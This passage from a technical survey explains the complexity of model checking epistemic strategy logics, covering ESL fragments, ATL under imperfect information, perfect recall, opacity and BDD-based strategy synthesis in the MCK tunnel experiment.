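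The table for all 288 states takes 288 bits per subformula. LTL model checking is already PSPACE-complete, so adding knowledge and strategic indices does not raise the complexity class.

### Where both methods fail

In the Turing machine proof, the truth of the formula after ∃x depends on the rest of the run, so the algorithm for ESL⁻ can't evaluate it at a single pair. The table method fails because num(x) applies a knowledge operator to a formula containing x, and its truth value changes with x. With 20-bit addresses, the algorithm would need 1,048,576 versions of the table for the same run, one for each value of x.

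A logic can contain both ∃x and all of CTL\* without this problem if ∃x applies only to formulas whose truth depends on the current global state. The algorithm can then choose x, store it, and work with one table for that value. The extension of SLK with partial binding by He and colleagues uses this method. In this extension, a formula can fix the strategies of some agents and leave the others free, but strategy quantifiers cannot apply directly to a formula about a single run. Model checking is PSPACE-complete.

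The same method works for any ESL formula that meets this restriction, including all formulas of ESL⁻ and CTL\*K(σ). The exponential complexity can therefore arise only when the choice of x may depend on how the run continues.

### Strategies that store truth values

CTL\*K(σ) is PSPACE-hard because it contains LTL. For ESL⁻, Huang and van der Meyden start from *quantified Boolean formulas* such as

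∃v₁ ∀v₂ (v₁ ∨ v₂),

in which each variable is true or false. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

For a formula with n variables, the reduction builds an environment with two agents and a clock that runs from 0 to n. Each agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step and sees only the clock. The state records the clock and the agents' latest choices, so there are 4n + 1 states. A deterministic uniform strategy fixes one choice for each of the times 0 to n − 1, and these n bits represent values for v₁ to vₙ.

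The operator D_σ(1) keeps agent 1's strategy and lets agent 2's vary. No operator keeps only the first few bits of a strategy, so the reduction needs two agents. One agent's strategy stores the values chosen so far, while the other's ranges over all possibilities. The condition agree(m) discards every strategy that differs from the stored one in the first m bits. The remaining strategies include both values for the next variable, and the agents swap roles for the next quantifier.

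The example becomes

¬D_∅ ¬D_σ(1) (agree(1) → (v₁ ∨ v₂)),

where the values of v₁ and v₂ come from agent 2's strategy. Suppose the outer operator ¬D_∅ ¬ picks a strategy for agent 1 that begins with 1.

| Agent 2's strategy | Agrees on v₁ | v₁ ∨ v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | no | false |
| 01 | no | true |
| 10 | yes | true |
| 11 | yes | true |

Both strategies that agree with agent 1's strategy make v₁ ∨ v₂ true, so the formula is true. A strategy for agent 1 that begins with 0 would fail, because 00 would agree with it and make v₁ ∨ v₂ false.

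With 100 variables, the environment has only 401 states. The formula's only temporal operator is EX, which the reduction uses to read a bit from a strategy, and the formula does not use ∃x. Model checking is therefore already PSPACE-hard for CTL with knowledge and strategic indices, the fragment that ESL⁻ and CTL\*K(σ) share. Without the indices, model checking CTL with observational knowledge takes polynomial time.

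The formula in the reduction grows with the number of variables, but engineers usually check short formulas. If the formula is fixed and contains no common knowledge operator, both algorithms switch between "for some" and "for every" choices a fixed number of times, however large the environment is. With the usual rules for allowed strategies, this places the problem in the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes that starts with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. Theorists believe each of these classes is smaller than PSPACE. Checking a formula that involves only one choice of strategy can still be NP-hard.

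### Sorting the example properties

Most of the properties that Huang and van der Meyden use to motivate ESL fit into at least one of the two fragments.

| Property | ∃x | Temporal operators | Fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nondeducibility | yes | G at the front | ESL⁻ |
| Nondeducibility on strategies | yes | none | ESL⁻ |
| Agent i knows j's strategy | yes | none | ESL⁻ |
| A group has common knowledge of a winning strategy | yes | those of the goal | ESL⁻ for goals such as G p |
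| Agent i has de re knowledge of a winning strategy | no | those of the goal | CTL\*K(σ); also ESL⁻ for goals such as G p |
| Failure to erase a card number | no | EF | both |
| Nash equilibrium | no | X | CTL\*K(σ); also ESL⁻ if the game is deterministic |
| Implementation of a knowledge-based program | no | EX and those of the program | CTL\*K(σ) |

**Nondeducibility.** The formula G ¬∃x K_Lo ¬e_Hi(x) has to hold on every run, so AG can replace G, and the rest of the formula contains no temporal operator. Checking this property is much easier than the PSPACE bound suggests if the agents may use strategies that permit every action. Lo can then exclude one of Hi's local states exactly when no reachable state combines it with what Lo sees, and a program can list all reachable combinations in polynomial time.

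**Nondeducibility on strategies.** Here x stands for one of exponentially many strategies, so spelling out ∃x as an "or" would make the formula exponentially long. One can avoid this by listing Lo's observations instead, of which there are at most as many as there are states. For each observation o that occurs anywhere, the following formula must be true:

D_∅ ¬K_σ(Hi) ¬o.

This property means that every strategy of Hi's is compatible with Lo seeing o. CTL\*K(σ) can therefore also express it if the environment has a label for each observation.

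**Erasure.** The symbol ⋁ₓ in the formula for the credit card example is an ordinary "or" with one part for each possible card number, and EF belongs to CTL, so the formula is in both fragments. But with 16-digit numbers it would have 10¹⁶ parts, and an explicit environment would need at least as many states. An engineer would have to replace the card numbers with a few representative values.

**Equilibrium.** The formula for a best response contains X without A or E. If the game and the strategies are deterministic, there is only one next state, so X can be replaced by AX, which puts the formula in ESL⁻ too. For a game with a single move, a program can go through the joint actions in the transition table and compare the payoffs in polynomial time. Huang and van der Meyden also use these operators to express *perfect cooperative equilibrium*, in which each player does at least as well as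 it could if the other player always gave a best response.

**Knowledge-based programs.** A knowledge-based program makes an agent's actions depend on what it knows. A train might follow the instruction "enter if you know that the other train is outside, otherwise skip". This is circular because what the train knows depends on how the trains behave. An *implementation* is a joint strategy that permits exactly the actions whose conditions are true when everyone follows that strategy. A program can have one implementation, several, or none.

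Huang and van der Meyden write a CTL\*K(σ) formula that is true exactly when the current joint strategy is an implementation. Polynomial memory is therefore enough to decide whether an implementation exists and whether all implementations satisfy a given specification. Earlier work had already established the result on existence. The formula does not cover programs whose conditions mention common knowledge.

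### A property outside both fragments

The property "whatever agent i sees now, it will see again later in the same run" is

G ∃x (eᵢ(x) ∧ XF eᵢ(x)).

The formula contains ∃x, so it is not in CTL\*K(σ), and it contains XF without A or E, so it is not in ESL⁻. It is still easy to check, even though it also applies ∃x to a formula about a single run, as in the Turing machine proof.

The condition eᵢ(x) leaves no real choice, because x has to match i's present observation. An explicit environment gives agent i at most one observation per state, so a list of LTL formulas can replace the original, one for each observation o:

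G (o → XF o).

Since these formulas have to hold on all runs, a model checker can test the CTL formula AG (o → AX AF o) instead. This takes polynomial time under a given joint strategy, or if the agents may use strategies that permit every action. In the eight-state tunnel, the property is false for T1. T1 sees Away, Red at the start, but if the controller skips forever, T1 waits forever and never sees Away, Red again.

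Replacing ∃x with a list works well here because x has few relevant values. In the Turing machine proof, x stands for a strategy, which can store any of exponentially many addresses. Many nested quantifiers can together range over exponentially many values even without strategies. If an agent sees one bit at a time, a formula can refer to the next 20 bits with 20 variables, which together have about a million possible values. Such a formula could replace num(x) in the Turing machine proof. So quantifying over ordinary observations can also require exponential memory if the number of quantifiers is unlimited.

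### ATL with memoryless strategies

Model checking ATL with uniform memoryless strategies is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. Schobbens found the algorithm, and Jamroga and Dix proved the matching lower bound. As *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes it, the algorithm starts with the innermost formulas of the form ⟨⟨S⟩⟩ p. It guesses a uniform strategy for the group S, removes the transitions that the strategy never uses, and runs the CTL algorithm on what remains.

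For example, to check that T1 can prevent a collision in the tunnel, the algorithm can guess "always skip", remove T1's other actions, and confirm that no remaining run has both trains inside. It repeats the check for every state and records where ⟨⟨S⟩⟩ p is true. It then treats ⟨⟨S⟩⟩ p as a basic fact when it evaluates the larger formulas that contain it. In total, the algorithm calls an NP solver polynomially many times.

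This method works because an ATL formula passes on only the table and discards the strategy that S used. In the reduction from quantified Boolean formulas, by contrast, each operator must refer to strategies chosen by the operators that enclose it. Model checking ATEL is also Δ₂ᴾ-complete when strategies are uniform and memoryless. Huang and van der Meyden consider the gap between Δ₂ᴾ and PSPACE strong evidence that CTL with knowledge and strategic indices can express more than ATEL.

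*I Would If I Could* extends ATEL with updates that change the actions available to agents. The algorithm must apply an update before it evaluates any formula within the update's scope, because the update may change the group's strategies.

Some restrictions on what agents see make ATL easier to check. Jamroga and Knapik, in *Some Things are Easier for the Dumb and the Bright Ones*, study formulas about the abilities of single agents. If an agent has m actions and at most k different observations, it has at most mᵏ strategies. When k is fixed, a program can try them all in polynomial time.

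The problem remains Δ₂ᴾ-complete even if the agent has almost perfect information and never confuses more than two states. The proof replaces each large group of states that look alike to the agent with a tower of intermediate states, where the agent must repeat its chosen action at every level or reach a dead end. At each level, the agent confuses one pair of states, so it must choose the same action in both. For three states and two actions, the tower has six levels.

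The complexity can also depend on where a strategy has to succeed. Under the *objective* reading of ATL, it has to work from the actual state, while under the *subjective* reading it has to work from every state that some member of the group considers possible. He and colleagues list the complexity of both readings for a logic whose formulas describe only the next step. The objective version takes polynomial time on explicit models, because only the action in the actual state matters. The subjective version is NP-hard and in Δ₂ᴾ.

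### Richer goals and probabilities

ATL\* allows any LTL formula as a goal, so the algorithm must do an LTL check after each guess, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) adds conditions on agents' average payoff over an infinite run. Model checking with memoryless strategies remains PSPACE-complete under these conditions.

Adding probabilities does not necessarily raise the complexity either. In *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*, Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2023) study a probabilistic version of ATL that can express, for example, that a group of voters has a strategy that gets a candidate selected with probability at least one half. If the group's strategies are uniform, memoryless and deterministic, verification is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, just as it is without probabilities.

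The algorithm again guesses a strategy and removes the actions the strategy does not use. It then merges all the other agents into one opponent who sees everything. The result is a *Markov decision process*, a model with one decision-maker and random transitions, for which efficient methods exist.

In *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2024) obtain the same complexity class for *natural strategies* when the group's strategies are deterministic. Natural strategies limit how complicated an agent's rule may be but can include some memory. If the group may also randomize, the upper bound rises to EXPSPACE.

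The following table compares the main logics for explicit models and memoryless strategies.

| Logic | Complexity of model checking |
|---|---|
| CTL with observational knowledge, no strategies | polynomial time |
| ATL and ATEL with uniform strategies | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Probabilistic ATL, deterministic strategies for the group | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| ATL\*, with or without mean-payoff conditions | PSPACE-complete |
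| SLK, with or without partial binding | PSPACE-complete |
| ESL⁻ | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL\*K(σ) | PSPACE-complete |
| Full epistemic strategy logic | EXPSPACE-complete |

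## How agents' memory changes the cost

The complexity results for epistemic strategy logic assume that agents know only what follows from their present observation. Many real agents also remember what they have seen. If agents have *perfect recall*, their knowledge depends on everything they have observed so far, and model checking requires much more computation. If their strategies can also depend on all these observations, model checking can become undecidable.

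### Tracking what an agent considers possible

Consider a machine with three states, Ready (R), Working (W) and Broken (B). It starts in Ready and always goes from there to Working. From Working it can go to any of the three states, and once Broken it stays Broken. A technician sees a lamp that is green in Ready and red in the other two states.

Suppose the machine goes through Ready, Working, Ready, Working. The table shows which states the technician considers possible in each round, under four assumptions about memory.

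| Round | Lamp | Present observation only | Observation and clock | Perfect recall, no clock | Perfect recall and clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | green | R | R | R | R |
| 1 | red | W, B | W | W, B | W |
| 2 | green | R | R | R | R |
| 3 | red | W, B | W, B | W, B | W |

In round 1, a technician with a clock can rule out Broken because the machine cannot break that early. By round 3, the clock alone is no longer enough, but a technician who also remembers the green lamp in round 2 knows that the machine has just left Ready and cannot be Broken yet. Without a clock, the technician notices only when the lamp changes and cannot tell one red round from ten. Logicians call perfect recall *synchronous* if the agent has a clock and *asynchronous* if not.

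With synchronous perfect recall, the technician knows in round 1 that the machine is not Broken. If the lamp stays red in round 2, the technician no longer knows this, even if the machine is still Working. The technician can therefore know different things in the same state, so a model checker has to track the technician's *information set*, the set of states the technician considers possible, rather than just group the states that look alike. After each round, it collects the successors of all states in the set and keeps those that match the new observation. For example, the successors of {W} are R, W and B, and a red lamp leaves {W, B}.

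Suppose there is also a manager who sees no lamp and only counts the rounds. To decide whether the manager knows what the technician knows, the checker must track which combinations of machine state and information set the manager considers possible.

| Round | Machine state and technician's information set |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ready with {R} |
| 1 | Working with {W} |
| 2 | Ready with {R}; Working with {W, B}; Broken with {W, B} |
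| 3 | Ready with {R}; Working with {W}; Working with {W, B}; Broken with {W, B} |

In round 1 the manager knows that the technician knows that the machine is not Broken. In round 2 the manager no longer knows this, because the technician's set may be {W, B}.

Three states form 7 non-empty sets, and a state can be paired with a set that contains it in 12 ways. The manager's information is one of the 4,095 non-empty sets of these pairs. For a formula about what the technician knows about the manager's knowledge of the technician's knowledge, the number of conceivable information sets has 7,399 digits. Very few of them occur with this machine, but other systems can reach enough of them to make the growth unavoidable.

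### One exponential for each change of agent

In 1999, van der Meyden and Shilov proved that model checking LTL with knowledge and perfect recall is decidable but nonelementary. Adding the common knowledge operator makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every input.

The height of the tower of exponentials depends on the formula's *alternation depth*, which measures how often nested knowledge operators switch from one agent to another. A formula with no switches has depth one. In *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano (2024) proved that model checking is (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete at alternation depth k, settling a question that had been open for 20 years. The result holds for LTL, CTL and CTL\* with knowledge, under both synchronous and asynchronous perfect recall. In the examples, t is the technician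 and m is the manager.

| Alternation depth | Examples | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K_t p, K_t ¬K_t p | PSPACE-complete |
| 2 | K_m K_t p | EXPSPACE-complete |
| 3 | K_t K_m K_t p | 2-EXPSPACE-complete (memory 2 to the power of an exponential) |

Repeating the same agent costs nothing extra, because an agent knows the same things in all histories that it cannot tell apart.

At depth one, the algorithm follows a single run and stores the current state and one information set per agent. For 100 states and two agents, the sets take 200 bits. If any run satisfies the formula being tested, then some satisfying run starts repeating itself after at most exponentially many steps, and the algorithm can count that many steps with only polynomially many bits.

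At depth two, the algorithm first builds a larger system, in which each state consists of a state of the original system and an information set for every agent. If the original system has 100 states and two agents, the larger one can have about 1.6 × 10⁶² states. A subformula such as K_t p has a fixed value in each of these states, so the algorithm can record that value as a basic fact, leaving a formula of depth one. Every further alternation repeats the construction on a system that is already exponentially larger.

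The hardness proof uses only two agents and, at each depth, one fixed formula, while the model varies. Unlike for LTL, keeping formulas short therefore does not keep the complexity low. With perfect recall, checking a short formula about what one agent knows of another's knowledge can require exponential memory on an explicit model.

Some deeply nested formulas are nevertheless much easier to check. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio give an algorithm for formulas about the present and past that use "not" only in front of basic facts. It takes time polynomial in the number of states, however often the formula alternates between agents.

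"The manager knows that the technician knows that the machine is not Broken" is a formula of this kind. To refute it in round 2, one needs only three histories:

- Ready, Working, Ready: what actually happened.
- Ready, Working, Working: the manager cannot tell this from what actually happened.
- Ready, Working, Broken: the technician cannot tell this from the second history.

A program can follow all three side by side, storing three states at a time instead of sets of sets. This shortcut fails if the formula mixes "knows" with "does not know", because not knowing something depends on all the agent's alternatives together.

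In Cohen and Lomuscio's example, a sender passes a bit to a receiver through a channel that may delay it by a day. Once the receiver has held the bit for n days, there are 2n levels of knowledge of the form "the receiver knows that the sender knows that …". The model has six states. For n = 1, they put the running time of earlier algorithms at at least 2 to the power of 2⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, while their own bound is 6¹², or about 2.2 billion.

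### When agents know only the time

Under the *clock semantics*, an agent has a clock but no other memory, so it knows what follows from its present observation and the current time. Huang and van der Meyden justify this semantics by citing protocols with timeouts, whose components use clock values that a purely observational model leaves out.

The clock semantics avoids the tower of sets. At any time, all agents start from the same set, which contains every state the system can be in then. Each agent keeps the states that match its own observation. For the machine, the common set is {R} in round 0, {W} in round 1 and {R, W, B} from round 2 on. The checker needs only this one set, however many agents reason about one another.

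Model checking LTL or CTL\* with knowledge under the clock semantics is PSPACE-complete, even with common knowledge. Huang and van der Meyden announced PSPACE-completeness for CTL in 2010. Bozzelli and colleagues later reported that the proof shows only hardness for each level of the polynomial hierarchy, and van der Meyden confirmed this to them. The exact complexity for CTL is therefore open. If the only temporal operators are EX and EF, the problem is in Δ₂ᴾ.

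| What agents remember | CTL with knowledge | LTL or CTL\* with knowledge | With common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | no change |
| only the time | in PSPACE, hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy | PSPACE-complete | no change |
| everything, depth k | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (k−1)-EXPSPACE-complete | undecidable |

Perfect recall makes model checking hard because agents can learn over time. Bozzelli and colleagues also consider systems with *no learning*, where an agent that cannot tell two situations apart never gains the information to do so. With synchronous perfect recall, model checking such systems takes only polynomial space, even with common knowledge.

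### Diagnosing a hidden fault

Temporal operators such as F and G concern the present and future. Engineers who monitor a system often ask about the past, for example whether a fault has occurred. Let "once f" mean that f is true now or was true at some earlier time. If f marks the moment of a fault that observer a cannot see directly, the requirement that a eventually finds out is

G (f → F K_a once f).

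The operator "once" is necessary because the fault may last only one round, and the observer often finds out later. Bollig, Függer and colleagues compare three systems in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*. In each system, the observer sees the signals p and r but not f. Each system can also run forever without a fault, and then the observer sees p in every round. The table shows a run of each system with a fault in round 3.

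| System | What happens | What the observer sees | When the observer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, p, p and f, p, p, p, … | p, p, p, p, p, p, … | never |
| 2 | p, p, f, p, p, p, … | p, p, nothing, p, p, p, … | from round 3 |
| 3 | p, p, p and f, p, p, r, r, … | p, p, p, p, p, r, r, … | from round 6 |

In system 1, a run with a fault looks the same to the observer as a run without one. In system 2, the signal p is missing in the round of the fault and at no other time, so the observer knows at once that a fault has occurred. It still knows this after the signal returns because it remembers the gap, whereas an observer without memory would lose the knowledge in round 4.

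System 3 eventually switches from p to r after every fault, and the switch reveals the fault to the observer. There is no limit on how long this takes, so System 3 satisfies the requirement above but fails the stricter one that the observer must know within D rounds, however large D is. If D is 1,000, a run in which the switch comes 1,001 rounds after the fault is a counterexample.

Bollig and colleagues prove that the stricter requirement holds if and only if there is an alarm that relies only on the signals seen so far, never goes off without a fault, and is on from D rounds after any fault. D is written in binary in their logic, so 1,000 takes ten bits instead of a thousand copies of the operator X.

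With several observers, it may be enough for one of them to find out what happened. In another example, a device tests itself at startup. If the test succeeds, the device sends a report on one of two channels, and if it fails, the device sends nothing. Observer 1 sees only channel 1, and observer 2 sees only channel 2. After a failure, neither observer ever knows about it, because a report could have been sent on the channel they can't see. But they have distributed knowledge of the failure, since together they can see that both channels are silent.

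### Keeping an event secret

*Opacity* is the opposite requirement, that an observer never learns that a secret event has occurred:

G ¬K_a once sec.

If the fault is the secret, system 1 is opaque and systems 2 and 3 are not. System 3 is not opaque however long the secret stays hidden, because the first r reveals it.

This definition protects only one of the two possible answers. In the startup example, observer 1 never learns that the test failed, so the failure is opaque to it. But when a report arrives on channel 1, observer 1 knows that the test did not fail. If the absence of the event is confidential too, the requirement becomes

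G ¬(K_a once sec ∨ K_a ¬once sec),

which the startup device violates and system 1 satisfies.

Both forms assume time that passes in separate steps. For models with continuous time, opacity is undecidable.

### Why questions about the past cost more

All these formulas have alternation depth one. Without past operators, model checking at this depth is PSPACE-complete. Bollig and colleagues prove that past operators make it EXPSPACE-complete, even for formulas with one agent and a single knowledge operator. Model checking full epistemic strategy logic for agents who remember nothing falls into the same class, but for a different reason.

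Past operators cost more because the set of possible states no longer contains all the information that the checker needs. Suppose that a system can reach the state q in three ways:

- p is true in the first round, and the observer sees nothing.
- p is false in the first round, and the observer sees nothing.
- p is true in the first round, and the observer sees the signal r.

The observer's information set is {q} afterwards in all three cases, but an observer who saw r knows that p was once true, while one who saw nothing does not. The checker therefore has to record with each possible state whether p has occurred. A formula with 20 independent conditions on the past requires 20 such yes-or-no records, so each state comes in about a million versions. An information set for a system with 100 states then takes up to 105 million bits (13 megabytes) instead of 100 bits.

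Bollig and colleagues use a tiling problem to show that no method avoids this growth. The task is to cover a grid with square tiles that have coloured edges, so that touching edges have the same colour. The grid has 2ᵐ columns and any number of rows. Deciding whether this is possible is EXPSPACE-complete.

A run of their system lists the tiles row by row, each with its column number in binary. Tiles that are side by side in the grid follow one another in the run, so a short formula can compare them. Tiles that are one above the other are 2ᵐ places apart, which is more than a million for m = 20. To compare these, the system can put an invisible mark L on one tile and an invisible mark U on another. The observer sees all the tiles but neither mark. At the end of the grid, the formula requires the following:

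K_a (if U is on the next tile after L with the same column number, then the colours match).

The observer considers every placement of the marks possible, so this single formula covers every pair of vertical neighbours. K_a ranges over the positions of the marks here, just as ∃x ranges over addresses in the proof for epistemic strategy logic. The test has to come at the end because memory fixes only the tiles that the observer has already seen. The formula therefore needs past operators to refer back to the grid.

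For one or two simple events, an engineer can avoid this added complexity by adding a variable to the model that switches on when the event occurs and stays on. "Once f" then becomes a statement about the present state. Each such variable at most doubles the number of states. Without past operators, the formula belongs to the PSPACE-complete case again.

### Strategies that use memory

In all these examples, the agents' behaviour is part of the model. If the checker also has to find strategies that may depend on everything the agents have observed, the problem can become undecidable, even for simple formulas without knowledge operators. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman announced this for ATL and credited unpublished work by Yannakakis. Many others repeated the claim before Dima and Ţiplea gave a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*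 (2011).

Their proof uses three agents and the formula

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ok,

which means that agents 1 and 2 together can keep the system out of an error state forever, whatever agent 3 does. For any Turing machine, they build a system in which this is true exactly if the machine, started on an empty tape, never halts. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all machines, so no algorithm can decide the ATL formula for all systems.

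Each run of the system represents one cell of the machine's tape, or a separator between two cells, over the whole course of the computation. Agent 3's choices determine which one it is. Agents 1 and 2 each see a single on/off signal and can tell runs apart only by remembering when their signal appeared. Suppose that the machine's head is at cell 2 and has to move right to cell 3. The system passes this information along as follows:

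1. In the run for cell 2, agent 1 must announce the move to avoid the error state.
2. The run for the separator between cells 2 and 3 looks the same to agent 1, so agent 1 makes the same announcement there, and the separator's state records the move.
3. One round later, agent 2 must announce the move in the run for the separator.
4. The run for cell 3 looks the same to agent 2, so agent 2 makes the same announcement there, and the head arrives at cell 3.

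The two agents swap roles for a move to the left. Agents using perfect-recall strategies must therefore coordinate across unlimited numbers of runs that neither agent can tell apart. Dima and Ţiplea note that the strategies are easy to compute, so they attribute the undecidability mainly to what the agents cannot see.

For this reason, Huang and van der Meyden did not pursue a perfect-recall version of epistemic strategy logic, although it would have been easy to define.

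If all agents see the entire state, model checking is decidable again, but Mogavero and colleagues proved that for Strategy Logic it is nonelementary in the length of the formula. In the related logic of Belardinelli, model checking is k-EXPSPACE-hard for formulas whose strategy quantifiers switch k times between "for some" and "for every". For a fixed formula, however, the time is polynomial in the size of the model. The difficulty here therefore comes from the formula, whereas for knowledge with perfect recall it can come from the model alone.

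*One-Goal Strategy Logic* avoids most of this complexity. Each formula first quantifies over strategies for all the agents and then states a single temporal goal, although formulas can be nested. Model checking this fragment is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning it takes time 2 to the power of an exponential, as it does for ATL\* with perfect information and perfect recall. Because there is only one goal, Mogavero and colleagues can replace the choice among entire strategies with a series of choices among actions. The usual formula for a Nash equilibrium is outside the fragment because it compares the goals of several players.

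### Ways back to decidability

Agents have **hierarchical information** if we can order them so that each sees everything the agents before it see. In the encryption example, Lo sees the channel and the receiver sees the channel and the key, so they form a hierarchy. The two trains in the tunnel do not, because each sees only its own position and signal. Agents 1 and 2 in the undecidability proof do not either, because each sees something the other does not.

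Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2018) proved in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* that model checking is decidable if strategies chosen further inside a formula use observations at least as fine as those chosen further outside. The 2020 version, under the same title, applies this result to show that an algorithm can decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium when its players have hierarchical observations and deterministic strategies. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) showed in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that decidability results for several classes of games, including those with hierarchical observation, carry over to ATL\*.

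Maubert and Murano proved decidability for hierarchical systems with knowledge operators if knowledge is uninformed, meaning that agents do not take one another's strategies into account. With informed knowledge, even the problem of constructing strategies for several agents in such a system is undecidable. Maubert and Murano's result therefore does not cover the security examples in which an attacker knows the strategy of the encryption agent or the merchant.

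**Public actions.** Maubert and Murano also report that Belardinelli and others solved the model checking problem for an epistemic strategy logic on *broadcast systems*, in which agents act in public. This helps because the agents do not build up separate private histories. For example, if card players receive their cards once and then make every bid openly, they stay uncertain about the deal but know everything that has happened since. Their information sets can shrink as the game goes on.

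In *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge…*, Dima, Enea and Guelev (2010) let the members of a group act on their distributed knowledge, as if a supervisor collected everything they observe and told each of them only what to do. The group then behaves like a single agent with one information set, and model checking is decidable. The Turing machine proof of undecidability fails here because agents 1 and 2 together can tell apart runs that each of them confuses.

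**Bounded memory.** We can turn an agent with limited memory into one without memory by making its memory part of the system's state. For the train that rests for one round after each trip, one extra on/off variable that records whether it has just left the tunnel is enough. Bozzelli and colleagues note that if each agent's memory is a finite-state machine, the size of the enlarged system is polynomial in the sizes of the original system and the memory machines, but exponential in the number of agents. If agents remember the last n states, the enlarged system's size is exponential in n. With 100 states and n = 5, an agent could have up to 10 billion different memories.

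Another approach keeps perfect recall and accepts that the check may not give an answer. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2021) does this by checking parts of a formula on parts of the model that are easier to handle.

### Choosing a memory assumption

An attacker can write down everything it sees, so a check that assumes the attacker has no memory can miss a leak. Suppose a sender encrypts two secret bits, s₁ and s₂, with the same key bit k and sends them one after the other.

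| s₁, s₂ | Sent if k = 0 | Sent if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

An attacker who sees only the channel's current value learns nothing about the two secret bits, even with a clock, because 0 and 1 are each compatible with all four pairs of secrets. An attacker who remembers the first value when the second arrives knows whether the bits are equal. A model checker would find this leak if it assumes perfect recall, but would miss it under either weaker assumption.

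Perfect recall can be the wrong assumption for a device that stores data. Under perfect recall, the payment processor in the credit card example would count as knowing the card number forever once it had observed it, so no erasure procedure could pass. Observational knowledge depends only on the device's present contents, which determine whether the number is still in storage. A model can combine the two assumptions by treating the intruder as a separate agent with perfect recall who cannot see the processor's storage until the break-in. The intruder then remembers its own earlier observations but not the processor's.

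More memory can only add to what an agent knows about simple facts of the present state, so a requirement that an agent must *not* know such a fact is safest to check with perfect recall. If an agent *must* know the fact, as in fault diagnosis, the check should assume no more memory than the real monitor has. System 2 would pass with perfect recall, but a monitor that looks only at the latest signal would forget the fault after one round. This rule does not apply to requirements that combine both, such as that the technician must know that the manager does not know something, because more memory for the manager can make them false.

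Verifying a system against an attacker with perfect recall is also easier than the general results suggest. Secrecy from one attacker has alternation depth one, so checking it takes only polynomial space if the other agents' behaviour is part of the model and the formula has no past operators. If the attacker may also choose a strategy with memory, the problem is still decidable, because the decidability result for groups with pooled information covers a group of one. That result also covers several attackers who are in constant contact. But if attackers with perfect recall see different things and cannot communicate, no algorithm can decide in general what they can achieve together.

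## What existing tools have checked

Most tools that check strategies under partial observation assume agents without memory, because perfect recall can make the problem undecidable. Even with this restriction, the published experiments involve only a few trains, horses or prisoners. The tools are usually limited by the number of strategies rather than the number of states, since some failed checks involved very few states.

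### Storing many strategies in one diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a set of bit strings as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the bits. To check whether a string is in the set, a program starts at the top and follows the branch for 0 or 1 at each question until it reaches an end point marked "in the set" or "not in the set". The bits come in the same order on every path. The diagram omits questions whose answers make no difference and stores identical parts only once. A program can combine two diagrams, for example to find the strings their sets share, without listing the members.

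Huang and van der Meyden's *Symbolic Model Checking Epistemic Strategy Logic* uses BDDs to represent strategies as well as states. It encodes a deterministic uniform strategy as a bit string that lists, for each observation, the binary code of the action to take. In the tunnel example, a train has six possible observations and four actions. Each action's code takes two bits, so a strategy takes 12 bits.

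Suppose the code for Enter is 01. In 3,072 of its 4,096 strategies, T1 never enters when it is waiting at a red light. The BDD for this set has only two questions, one for each action bit at that view, because the other ten bits make no difference.

The order of the questions can greatly affect how many the diagram needs. Consider the set of joint strategies in which T1 and T2 follow the same rule. If the questions cover the first bit of T1, then the first bit of T2, and so on, the diagram needs 36 questions. If all of T1's bits come before any of T2's, it needs 12,285, because it has to keep track of T1's entire strategy.

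To check a formula, Huang and van der Meyden add the strategy bits to the variables that describe the state. These bits stay fixed during a run, and each agent takes the action that its bits specify for what it currently observes. The CTL algorithm then checks all strategies at once. For "the trains never collide", it starts with every pair of a joint strategy and a state without a collision. It repeatedly removes pairs that can lead outside the set, until there are none left to remove. Each remaining pair consists of a strategy that prevents collisions and a state from which it does so.

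For each nested ∃x, the program adds another copy of the state and strategy bits to hold the value of x. With two trains and one quantifier, this makes 66 variables: 9 for the state, 24 for the strategies and 33 for x. (The program also needs variables for the next state.)

This method does not guarantee polynomial memory use. The PSPACE algorithm stores a few pairs at a time and recomputes everything else, while a BDD stores whole sets and can grow exponentially if the sets do not compress well.

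### The tunnel experiment

Huang and van der Meyden added this algorithm to the model checker MCK and gave it two tasks. In the first, the trains need a joint strategy that prevents collisions, lets every train waiting at a green light eventually enter, and ensures that no train stays in the tunnel forever. In the second, the trains follow the rule from the first example, and the controller needs a strategy that achieves the same three goals.

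For comparison, the experiments also included a method that goes through the strategies one at a time and uses BDDs only for the states. They ran on a 3.3 GHz processor with 500 MB of memory per process.

| Whose strategy | Trains | Strategy bits | Number of strategies | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trains | 2 | 24 | 16.8 million | 1.1 s | no result in 36 hours |
| trains | 3 | 36 | 69 billion | 35.9 s | not given |
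| trains | 4 | 48 | 281 trillion | 813.2 s | not given |
| controller | 2 | 7 | 128 | 1.4 s | 5.7 s |
| controller | 3 | 14 | 16,384 | 2.2 s | 852.1 s |
| controller | 4 | 26 | 67 million | 13,237.2 s | no result in 36 hours |

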